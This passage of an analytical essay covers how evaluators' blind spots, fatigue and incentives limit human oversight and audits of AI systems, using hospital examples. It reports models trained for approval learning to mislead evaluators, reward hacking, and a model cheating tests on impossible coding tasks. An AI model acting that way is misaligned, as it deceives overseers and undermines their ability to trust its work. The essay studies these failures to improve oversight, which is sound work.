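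The paper repeats the argument in six mathematical frameworks, and some versions again assume the gap. The version for training on human approval fails as stated, because human bias can vary between outputs without making a model that maximises approval fall short of the best possible model. For example, if a sound diagnosis is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, and doctors overrate faulty diagnoses by 0.5, the bias varies but the doctors still prefer the sound diagnosis. The bias would change their choice only if it were larger than the true difference in value.

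The version based on causal models is stronger, because it derives the gap from a property of the labels. Suppose that for some inputs, people would give the same labels with the same probabilities whichever of two answers was correct. The labels then contain no information about which answer is correct. If one answer has probability p of being correct and the other 1 − p, any model that relies on the labels is wrong with probability at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

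Suppose doctors approve every diagnosis of a panic attack in patients with a history of anxiety, whether or not it is right. Their labels would be the same if all those diagnoses were right or if all were wrong. If both possibilities were equally likely, a model trained on these labels could do no better on these patients than a coin toss. This supports the general claim that a blind spot can create an error floor, and it shows that the floor comes from labels that do not change when the truth does, not from human involvement as such.

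A current language model may not satisfy the first assumption in the sense that matters to a hospital. It may have read medical literature about a disease that the hospital's doctors do not recognise. Rodriguez Dominguez uses "human supervision" broadly enough to include that literature, but its errors may differ from the doctors' errors. Training the model to agree with the doctors could then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

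The paper's experiments on human preferences add little support. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies to predict which reply people preferred. On 300 new pairs, the models chose the preferred reply only 40% to 44% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. In a further test with 2,000 to 16,000 training pairs, all 24 reported accuracies were also below 50%. Results so consistently below chance suggest a mistake in the data or code, such as swapped labels.

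This test would not measure the proposed floor even if the models scored better, because it compares them with people's preferences rather than correct answers. According to the theory, a model can match human labels very well and still be wrong, which is a different problem from matching them poorly.

In the first test, adding a score from another language model raised accuracy to between 44% and 47%, still below chance. In the larger test, at 8,000 pairs, the models trained on human preferences alone did slightly better than the combined ones in all three cases.

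### How much information a label can carry

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives an error floor from the limited information in human feedback. In this model, a person first forms a judgement about what is wanted, then expresses it as a label, rating or comment. Each step can lose information, and no later step can restore it. The capacity, C, is the most information about the target that can get through both steps, measured here in bits.

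Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and that acting on the wrong one costs at least L. Cao applies Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to obtain:

average cost ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

In the proof, each target requires a different action, so if a model usually acted correctly, its action would usually reveal the target. But identifying one target out of M takes about log₂ M bits, and the feedback supplies at most C bits.

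For example, a doctor who knows which of 1,024 diseases a patient has may give the model only a yes-or-no answer. Identifying the disease takes ten bits and the answer carries at most one, so with L = 1 the model must be wrong at least 80% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would require at least eight bits of feedback.

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower this floor. This holds in the model because each target comes with only one feedback signal, so answers about a thousand other patients, each with a separately chosen disease, do not help identify this patient's disease.

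Training labels often concern one fixed rule, however. Suppose the 1,024 possibilities are different rules for recognising a faulty diagnosis, and every label is evidence about the same rule. Then n labels can carry up to nC bits, and the floor becomes:

average cost ≥ L × (1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M)

If each label provides one bit, this floor reaches zero after nine labels. Ten reliable yes-or-no answers would identify the rule exactly if each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities.

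If doctors make independent mistakes, each new label adds information about the truth. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule and every label follows it, a million labels contain no more information about the truth than the rule does. Cao's conclusion then holds again, though for a reason outside the model, which assumes that errors in judgement are independent from one example to the next.

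Cao also uses capacity to derive an upper limit on the true error rate, so the two limits form a range. The upper limit is loose. With one bit per label, it is at least 59 percentage points above the training error, however many labels there are. A particular model may do much better, but capacity alone cannot guarantee it.

### Two worlds that produce the same labels

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers feedback that is biased on an unknown share α of cases. Suppose two treatments, A and B, work equally well for most patients, but one is better for a share α. The better treatment is A in one possible world and B in the other. A model may ask evaluators n times which treatment they prefer, and loses value γ if it then chooses the wrong one.

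On the cases that matter, the evaluators' preference differs from a coin toss by only ε. A model has to tell the two worlds apart to choose well, but only about αn of its queries concern informative cases, and each of these supplies little information. Gaikwad obtains the bound:

expected loss ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−nακ)

Here κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε), which is close to 8ε² when ε is small.

In the paper's abstract, Gaikwad states that any learning algorithm needs exponentially many samples. The bound does not show this. It allows the loss to fall exponentially as n grows. To reduce the loss to η, the model needs at least:

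n ≥ ln(γ / 4η) / (ακ)

With α = 4%, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of 1% of γ, this is about 990 queries. Halving α doubles the number, and halving ε roughly quadruples it. Cutting the target loss to 0.1% of γ adds only about 710 queries.

The labels have a more serious problem. The proof assumes that evaluators prefer A with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the current version of the paper defines these as the probabilities of preferring the better treatment. Because the better treatment also switches between worlds, evaluators prefer A with the same probability in both. The two worlds therefore produce the same distribution of labels, and no number of queries can tell the worlds apart.

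| Evaluators' behaviour | Preference for A when A is better | Preference for A when B is better | Can labels separate the worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly favour the better treatment | ½ + ε | ½ − ε | Yes |
| Slightly favour the worse treatment | ½ − ε | ½ + ε | Yes, if the model knows that they do |
| Slightly favour A | ½ + ε | ½ + ε | No |

An earlier version of the paper described evaluators who favour the worse treatment. The current definition describes evaluators who favour treatment A whether or not it is better, which is what confirmation bias would produce in doctors who already believe in A. The mistake in the proof therefore leads to a more realistic example and a stronger conclusion, because the number of labels required from these doctors is infinite rather than exponential.

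Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle", a tool that flags the cases on which feedback is unreliable. With α = 4% and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 230 labels on flagged cases, which means drawing roughly 5,760 cases. This works if evaluators are known to favour the worse treatment, because the model can then reverse their verdicts. It does not work if they favour A in both worlds, because the labels on flagged cases are still the same in both. Even then, a hospital could use the flags to see where it needs some other kind of evidence.

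### Training for human approval

A model that imitates labels makes mistakes on the cases where the labels are wrong. A model trained to win approval can also change how often those cases arise, because it chooses its own outputs.

Suppose an AI system writes several treatment plans for each patient, and the hospital keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. Each plan has a 4% chance of combining two drugs in a dangerous way that none of the doctors recognises. If dangerous plans score slightly higher than sound ones, perhaps because they are simpler, the hospital keeps a dangerous plan whenever there is one. That affects 4% of patients if the system writes one plan for each, 34% if it writes ten and 87% if it writes fifty. If dangerous plans score slightly lower, the same selection almost eliminates them.

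Under optimisation, the same blind spot can therefore do far more harm than under imitation, or almost none, depending on a small difference in approval. Training with a reward model usually adjusts the AI gradually instead of choosing among finished plans, but it also pushes the AI towards whatever scores best.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on predicted human approval. The study used 250 questions about long stories and 250 programming problems to compare language models before and after this training. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

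For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar stories and one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They noticed that evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

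| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose, but the answers hardly became more accurate. With the first reward model, the evaluators' detection rate, s, fell from 0.59 to 0.35. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers about the stories. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed simple tests but failed others. Evaluators became more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

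Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, written for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

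*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* does not dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers. But they were judging models that had exploited a faulty setup, so the figures are a poor estimate of how much normal training reduces s.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss AI agents that carry out safety research. They argue that human reviewers reject the mistakes they notice, so training the agents on this feedback leaves mistakes that reviewers are unlikely to notice. This can happen even if the agents have no hidden aim and are not trying to deceive anyone.

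The example of the three doctors who reviewed 3,000 diagnoses shows how strong this effect could be. Of the 600 faulty diagnoses, 120 were in their shared blind spot, and each doctor caught 460 of the other 480. Suppose the hospital trains the AI on one doctor's labels, and training corrects every faulty diagnosis that this doctor flagged. This leaves 140 faults, so the failure rate falls from 20% to 4.7%. If the same doctor reviews the new diagnoses, they will catch about 19 of the 140, so their detection rate falls from 0.77 to 0.14 even though they are just as careful as before.

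However, the number of faults the doctor misses has fallen only slightly, from 140 before training to about 121 afterwards. Concentrating errors in the blind spot makes a clean review much weaker evidence of safety, but the outputs get worse only if training creates new hidden faults, as in the example where dangerous treatment plans score higher than sound ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to make errors harder to spot over time. They support this with an argument and examples, but report no experiment that measures it.

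They also give other reasons why reviewers may miss errors in AI research:

- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers may not think to look for this.
- Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes. Ten papers that all rely on the same wrong assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

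Some of their evidence concerns errors that are easier to find. They report that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried to cheat the tests in 45% of runs on impossible coding tasks. This shows that models can take shortcuts under pressure, but evaluators could count only the cheating they noticed, so the rate is little help in estimating how many errors go unnoticed.

### Signals that do not come from the evaluator

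The floor that Rodriguez Dominguez describes applies only while all the information about the correct answer comes from people. The paper also shows that adding a signal with information about the correct answer that the human labels lack cannot raise the floor and will usually lower it. If the signal and labels together determine the answer, the floor disappears.

The extra information also has to concern the blind spot. Software that checks drug doses would give a hospital new information about many treatment plans, but none about a disease that its doctors do not recognise. The result concerns a lower limit on error, and reducing that limit does not guarantee that the model improves.

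People often run a program to get evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement. A program that crashes has failed, however convincing it looks. But people usually choose the tests, which can miss the same errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as a reward, and these let partly wrong programs pass. The full benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people without a time limit, and a wrong program is much less likely to pass them all.

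Rodriguez Dominguez tested adding a second signal to a score standing in for human supervision, using pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The added signal was whether the solution matched the answer key, so it picked the right solution 100% of the time on its own. The human supervision score alone did so 69.6% of the time, and giving the two equal weight raised this to 98.3%. The experiment illustrates the remedy but does not show how well it works with the incomplete evidence available in practice.

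A programming experiment in the same paper shows that a good signal helps only if it affects the final score. Test results alone identified the correct program every time, but an equal mixture of test results and the supposed human score was right only 48.1% of the time, no better than the human score alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the software rescaled the two scores before combining them.

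Retrieval can help when reviewers lack a fact that someone else has published, as in FutureHouse's recheck of exam answers. Signals from inside a model might also help. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the probe had scored 99.3% at detecting deliberately planted faulty behaviour, where guessing scores 50%, but it did no better than chance at detecting the wrong answers in their experiment.

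Direct measurement can be more reliable. Suppose 20% of the 3,000 diagnoses are faulty, but one of the doctors flagged only 16.3%. The hospital chooses 500 diagnoses at random and orders a follow-up examination that settles whether each is right. These examinations should show that the doctor's labels understate the failure rate by about 3.7 percentage points. The hospital can add this correction to the doctor's figure and estimate the failure rate to within about 1.9 points, with 95% confidence. The margin would be about 3.2 points if it used only the examinations, so biased labels are still useful when a smaller, accurate sample is available to correct them.

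*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to training. Its method, DB-DPO, combines many cheap but biased preferences from AI judges with a small number of accurate human preferences, and corrects the systematic differences between them. The guarantee requires the human labels to be accurate. Experts cannot provide accurate labels in a blind spot they share, so the hospital would need examinations or later patient outcomes instead.

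Correcting the overall failure rate does not show which of a model's diagnoses to change. To show that, the accurate sample must include enough cases from the blind spot. The 500 examinations would include about 20 of the blind spot's 120 faults. In each, the doctors approved a diagnosis that the examination contradicted, and 20 such cases may be enough for someone to notice the disease they have in common. If the blind spot were a tenth as large, the sample would include only about two, which could easily be mistaken for random errors. A tool like Gaikwad's that flagged patients with doubtful labels would then be valuable, because the hospital could order more examinations for them.

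## How many outputs must be reviewed when evaluators miss failures

If doctors review 299 of a hospital's diagnoses and find no faults, the hospital can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but only if the doctors recognise every fault. If they miss some, an audit that finds no faults is still informative, but the hospital has to review more diagnoses or make a weaker claim about the failure rate.

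### Allowing for missed faults

Suppose a share p of the diagnoses is faulty and a doctor has detection rate s. A randomly chosen diagnosis then leads to a correct flag with probability p × s, so ps takes the place of p in the audit formula:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ps)

With p = 1%, δ = 5% and s = 0.5, the hospital needs 598 clean reviews, twice as many as before. For small p the number needed is close to 3/(ps), so a review by a doctor who catches half of all faults counts for about half as much as a review by a perfect one. Because s tends to fall as faults become rarer, ruling out a failure rate half as large can take more than twice as many reviews.

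Overestimating s leads to too few reviews, so the stated guarantee is stronger than the evidence supports. A hospital that used the radiologists' detection rate from the laboratory session, 0.88, would require 339 reviews with no failures found. At their rate in the clinic, 0.70, it would need 427. If it stopped at 339, a system with a 1% failure rate would have a 9% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

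An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose half of the doctors catch 90% of faults and the other half catch 10%, for an average of 50%. If the hospital assigns each of the 598 files to a random doctor, a system that fails on 1% of files has a 5% chance of passing the review, as planned. If one randomly chosen doctor reads all 598, the chance rises to 28%, because a doctor who catches only 10% of faults will probably find none.

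Even reading every output in a small batch may not be enough. A batch of 400 diagnoses with a 1% failure rate contains four faults, and a doctor with s = 0.5 has a 6% chance of missing all four, so a single reading by this doctor cannot give 95% confidence.

Veterinary scientists have long used this arithmetic to show that a disease is absent from a country's herds. They choose a "design prevalence", which plays the role of p, and calculate the chance that a survey would find nothing if the disease were that common. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes early work that assumed a perfect test. Later work allowed for test errors and for animals that live in groups.

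The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* applies the correction to a cattle disease. For a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds, a test that detects 80% of infections and 95% confidence, it gives a sample size of 106 herds, which matches the formula. A perfect test would require 85. A preliminary study in Bulgaria had put the test's detection rate at 59%, which would require 144 herds, but later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%. Assuming 59% instead of 80% therefore adds 38 herds to the survey, whereas correcting for test errors at 80% adds 21.

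Manufacturers face the same problem in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects a sample from a lot and accepts the lot if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974) modelled inspectors who miss defects and reject good items. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, consider a plan that samples 150 items and allows up to five defects. Under this plan, a large lot with 5% defective items passes about 23% of the time if inspectors are perfect, and about 38% of the time if they miss 15% of defects. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring inspectors' errors in designed experiments and accounting for them in the plan.

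Standard acceptance sampling plans, including the international standard ISO 2859, still assume that inspectors make no mistakes, according to *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025). *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies acceptance sampling to labelled AI datasets.

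### The floor set by a blind spot

Now suppose that a share β of all diagnoses falls in a region where the doctor cannot detect any faults, and that the doctor's detection rate is s everywhere else. Clean reviews carry no information about the blind region, and in the worst case every diagnosis in it is faulty. To rule out a total failure rate of p, the hospital therefore has to show that visible faults make up less than p − β of all diagnoses:

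n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − s(p − β))

For a target of 3% and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Blind region, β | Detection rate elsewhere, s | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 |
| None | 0.5 | 199 |
| 2% | 1 | 299 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 2.9% | 0.5 | 5,990 |
| 3% | Any | No number is enough |

The number of reviews required grows without limit as the blind region approaches the target. No audit by this doctor can certify a total failure rate at or below β, even if the doctor reads every diagnosis.

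After n clean reviews, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of β + (1 − δ^(1/n))/s. A hospital that treated its doctor as perfect would take 598 clean reviews as evidence that the failure rate was below 0.5%. If s is 0.5 and β is 2%, the same reviews are evidence only that it is below 3%.

The worst case may be far too pessimistic, since an AI system can correctly diagnose a disease that doctors do not recognise. But the hospital needs other evidence before it can assume this. If follow-up examinations showed that at most a quarter of the diagnoses in the blind region were faulty, the floor would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

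A hospital might prefer to avoid the floor by including the blind spot in the detection rate. The three doctors in the example, whose shared blind spot held a fifth of the faults, had an overall detection rate of 0.77, so they would need 390 clean reviews to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But the blind spot contained at least 4% of all diagnoses, so under the worst-case formula they could never rule out that failure rate.

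The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about the AI system. A fixed rate of 0.77 implies one hidden fault for every four visible ones, so a system with few visible faults must also have few hidden ones. The worst-case formula does not require any link between visible and hidden faults.

Training on the doctors' verdicts can break that link. In the earlier example, it reduced a doctor's overall detection rate from 0.77 to 0.14. At that rate, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 2,139 clean reviews, and a hospital still relying on 390 would have far less assurance than it believed. The fixed detection rate is reasonable for a system that resembles the one on which the hospital measured it, but the more conservative bound is safer for a system that has since learned from the same doctors.

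### More evaluators for each output

If three doctors independently review the same diagnosis and one flag is enough, a fault escapes only when all three miss it. With s = 0.5, this happens with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5% of faults. The hospital then needs fewer diagnoses to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but more work:

| Doctors per diagnosis | Faults caught | Diagnoses needed | Total reviews |
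|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 598 | 598 |
| 2 | 75% | 398 | 796 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 341 | 1,023 |

A repeat review helps only if the diagnosis is faulty and the earlier doctors missed the fault. A doctor is more likely to find a fault in a diagnosis that nobody has reviewed. For a large batch, it is therefore more efficient to review more diagnoses once each than to review fewer repeatedly.

Repeated review makes more sense when diagnoses are scarce or when the aim is to stop faults from reaching patients. If three independent doctors each read every diagnosis in the batch of 400, there is about a 0.02% chance that they miss all four faults. If they each read all 10,000 diagnoses in the larger batch, they catch 87.5% of the faults, compared with half for one doctor.

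Adding doctors does not shrink a blind spot they all share. With β = 2%, three doctors can rule out a 3% failure rate with 341 diagnoses, but even thirty could not rule out a 2% rate. Doctors with different blind spots can rule out lower rates, because only the region that all of them miss sets the floor. If each of three doctors has a blind region of 2% but all three share only 0.5%, the floor is 0.5%. The hospital may need more reviews to get close to that floor, since some faults will be visible to only one of the three.

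The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of doctors. If the hospital counts a diagnosis as faulty only when at least two of the three doctors flag it, the combined detection rate is still 50%, no better than one doctor's. For evaluators who each catch 38% of faults, like the laypeople who questioned GPT-3.5, a majority vote would catch only 32%.

Maisano and colleagues nevertheless find that majority voting gives sampling plans that hold up well under moderate to high error rates, while requiring every inspector to approve an item is too severe unless errors are very rare. Their comparison also penalises rejecting good lots, which a majority vote helps to prevent. If each inspector wrongly rejects 2% of good items, three inspectors reject 5.9% when one flag is enough, but about 0.1% by majority. Majority voting suits inspectors who catch most defects, but when evaluators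 miss most of them, it is better to accept every flag and then investigate it.

### False alarms

A doctor with a 2% false alarm rate who reviews 598 sound diagnoses will flag about 12 of them. An audit that passes a system only if the doctor flags nothing would therefore reject almost every flawless system.

Disease surveys usually investigate each positive result until someone confirms or dismisses it. Meletis and colleagues explain that this is why survey planners normally assume no false positives. The hospital could also order a further examination for each of the 12 flagged diagnoses, which is little extra work compared with 598 reviews.

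Follow-up can also miss faults. If it confirms only 90% of the true faults that the doctor flags, the effective detection rate drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and the hospital needs 665 clean reviews. The rate would drop further if the second examiner shared the AI system's mistaken view of a disease and dismissed the first doctor's correct objections.

The hospital could instead tolerate up to a set number of flags. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that calculates the largest number of positive results compatible with a claim of low prevalence. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, for example, a survey of 500 people for intestinal tapeworm must find fewer than 15 positives to support a prevalence below 1%.

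This approach requires many more reviews when faults are much rarer than false alarms. With s = 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 2%, doctors flag 2% of diagnoses from a flawless system and 2.48% from a system that fails 1% of the time. The hospital would need roughly 10,000 reviews to tell these two systems apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, compared with 598 if it investigated every flag.

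The hospital would also have to know the false alarm rate very precisely. Suppose the true rate is 1.5%, but the hospital believes it is 2%. Doctors would then flag 1.985% of the diagnoses from a system that fails 1% of the time, slightly less than the 2% the hospital expects from a flawless system. *Verifying Elimination Programs* similarly warns that officials who overestimate the false positive rate may declare a region free of disease when it is not.

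### Correcting an estimated failure rate

Some audits are meant to estimate the failure rate, whatever it is, and not to show that it lies below a limit. Let r be the share of diagnoses that a doctor flags and f the false alarm rate. The flags come from faulty diagnoses that the doctor catches and sound ones that the doctor wrongly rejects:

r = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

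Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for medical tests in 1978. In the three-doctor example, each doctor flagged 16.3% of the diagnoses, with s = 0.77 and f = 1.25%. The correction gives 20%, the true failure rate.

The correction accounts only for mistakes that evaluators are known to make, so it gives the right answer here only because s includes the blind spot. If the hospital had measured s using planted errors that all lay outside the blind spot, it would have used 0.96 and obtained 16%, the same wrong figure as the Dawid–Skene model.

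A small validation sample can also leave the corrected estimate very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

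Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected people. If the one false positive among them had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. A hospital that audits a system with rare faults should therefore test its doctors on many correct diagnoses as well as faulty ones.

The error rates also have to apply to the work the hospital is auditing. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer and radiologists perform as they did in the clinic, with s = 0.70 and f = 20%. They would flag 20.5% of scans. If the hospital corrected that percentage using the rates from the laboratory session, s = 0.88 and f = 27%, it would estimate that minus 11% of patients had cancer. The hospital could tell that this estimate was wrong because a negative percentage is impossible, but a smaller mismatch in the rates would produce a wrong estimate that looked plausible.

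The correction fails when s equals f, because the evaluator then flags faulty and sound outputs equally often. When the two rates are close, small errors in r cause large errors in p. With s = 0.5 and f = 2%, the margin of error for p is about twice the margin for r, even if the hospital knows both rates exactly. Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval allows for uncertainty in those rates but relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

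### When more review makes evaluators worse

If doctors review a random share q of the diagnoses and notice a share s of the faults in them, they intercept a share q × s of all faults. More review helps if s stays constant, but s may depend on the workload. Suppose doctors read less carefully when they have more files, so that s(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. They would intercept 30% of faults by reading half of the files, about 34% by reading three-quarters, and 30% again by reading them all. A small increase in q helps only if s falls by a smaller percentage than q rises.

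In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this problem for AI coding agents, which can delete files or release software. A guard program scores each action for risk and either allows it or escalates it to a human reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions, 83 of them as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the workload reaches a set capacity. After that, the detection rate drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

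| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate with the best result | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's simulation shows that a plausible kind of fatigue could make full review worse than partial review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption, so these figures do not show how real people behave.

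The result also depends on how the guard chooses which actions to escalate. In this model, each review tires the reviewer for later actions but always has some chance of catching a fault, so if the guard chose at random, escalating more actions would always catch more faults on average. With a capacity of 25, the fatigue formula implies that about 59% of dangerous actions would get through at a random escalation rate of 64%, and about 52% at full escalation if the dangerous actions were evenly spread. Turan's guard does better with partial escalation because the actions it leaves out are safer than average, and the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier.

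A random audit has no such guard, so this kind of fatigue makes extra reviews less useful but not harmful. They become harmful only if a large workload makes evaluators less careful from the start, as with the doctors who skim.

Fatigue still raises the number of reviews an audit needs. When the detection rate s changes from one review to the next, the rates must add up to about 3/p, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out. Under Turan's assumed curve with a capacity of 25, a reviewer who never rested would need about 1,320 clean reviews to rule out a failure rate of 1%. A reviewer who stopped after every 25 and recovered fully would need 299, spread over 12 sittings.

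### Measured approval rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people who approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

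The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline matches the direction of Turan's curve, but detection starts far below the perfect level that the simulation assumes. An audit meant to rule out a 1% failure rate would require 1,761 clean reviews at a 17% detection rate and 5,990 at 5%.

The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because the code and projects were not their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test concerned dangerous commands. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic published the figures to support a change from manual approval to automated checks, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a detection rate this low for clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence that requiring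 people to click to approve a command does not ensure that they review it.

In ordinary use, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We cannot infer s from this figure alone, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a fault.

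*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important decisions. Rotation would help if reviewers' detection rate returned to its early level after a break. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires, and a break would not restore those. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the proposed remedies.

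### Paying people to look for rare failures

Evaluators may also miss faults because careful reading is not worth the effort to them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call one form of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI failures become rarer, motivating people to look for them costs more. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that an organisation may then rationally rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, delay adopting it, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

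For example, suppose careful reading costs a doctor effort worth $5 per diagnosis and catches 90% of faults, while signing without reading costs nothing and catches none. The hospital pays a bonus for every final diagnosis that proves correct. Careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by only 0.9p, so the bonus has to be at least 5/(0.9p) dollars:

| AI failure rate, p | Bonus needed for each correct diagnosis |
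|---|---|
| 10% | $56 |
| 1% | $556 |
| 0.1% | $5,556 |

The hospital would pay this on nearly every diagnosis, because the AI is nearly always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk. More complex payment rules may slow the growth to log(1/p), but payments still rise without limit if they depend only on whether the final answers are correct.

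The hospital could pay doctors only a bounty for each fault they flag that a follow-up examination confirms. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be $5,556, but a careful doctor would earn it on about one diagnosis in 1,100, for an average cost of $5 per diagnosis. However, a doctor might work for months without earning anything, and people who dislike risk would demand more. Bounties also reward speculative flags unless the hospital penalises false alarms.

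Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the worker a bonus for each one corrected. If the hospital made 5% of the AI's diagnoses deliberately wrong and paid $111 for each correction, careful reading would again earn the doctor about $5 per diagnosis, however often the AI fails by itself. The method requires that doctors cannot recognise the planted cases, since otherwise they could read only those carefully and sign the rest.

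Evidence that such payments improve oversight of AI is limited. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which money improved performance in traditional tasks. But in the experiments described earlier, a bonus made no clear difference to the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, and freelancers paid for correct answers still became more confident in wrong ones.

Those people may have lacked the knowledge to do better, however hard they tried. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* rules this out by assuming that a worker who makes the maximum effort detects every error. Workers then have no blind spots, and enough money can always raise s to 1. If no doctor on the rota recognises a disease, a larger bonus would pay for more careful reading but leave β unchanged.

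## Published oversight guarantees and the evaluator each one assumes

Other mathematical guarantees for oversight also depend on assumptions about people, but the evaluator's role varies. The evaluator may be a mentor whom an AI agent asks for help, an expert who labels a sample before the system releases answers without review, or an overseer who scores each action an agent proposes.

### Asking a mentor for help

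An AI agent could learn a dangerous job by asking an expert about unfamiliar cases, asking less often as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is safe. The agent handles T cases in turn. For each case xₜ, it either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff μₜ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that case. Catastrophe means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

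The probability of getting through all T cases safely is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's probability and its own:

regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here m(xₜ) is the mentor's action and yₜ is the agent's. Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for one case works almost as well in a similar one, with a loss in payoff of at most L times the distance between the cases.

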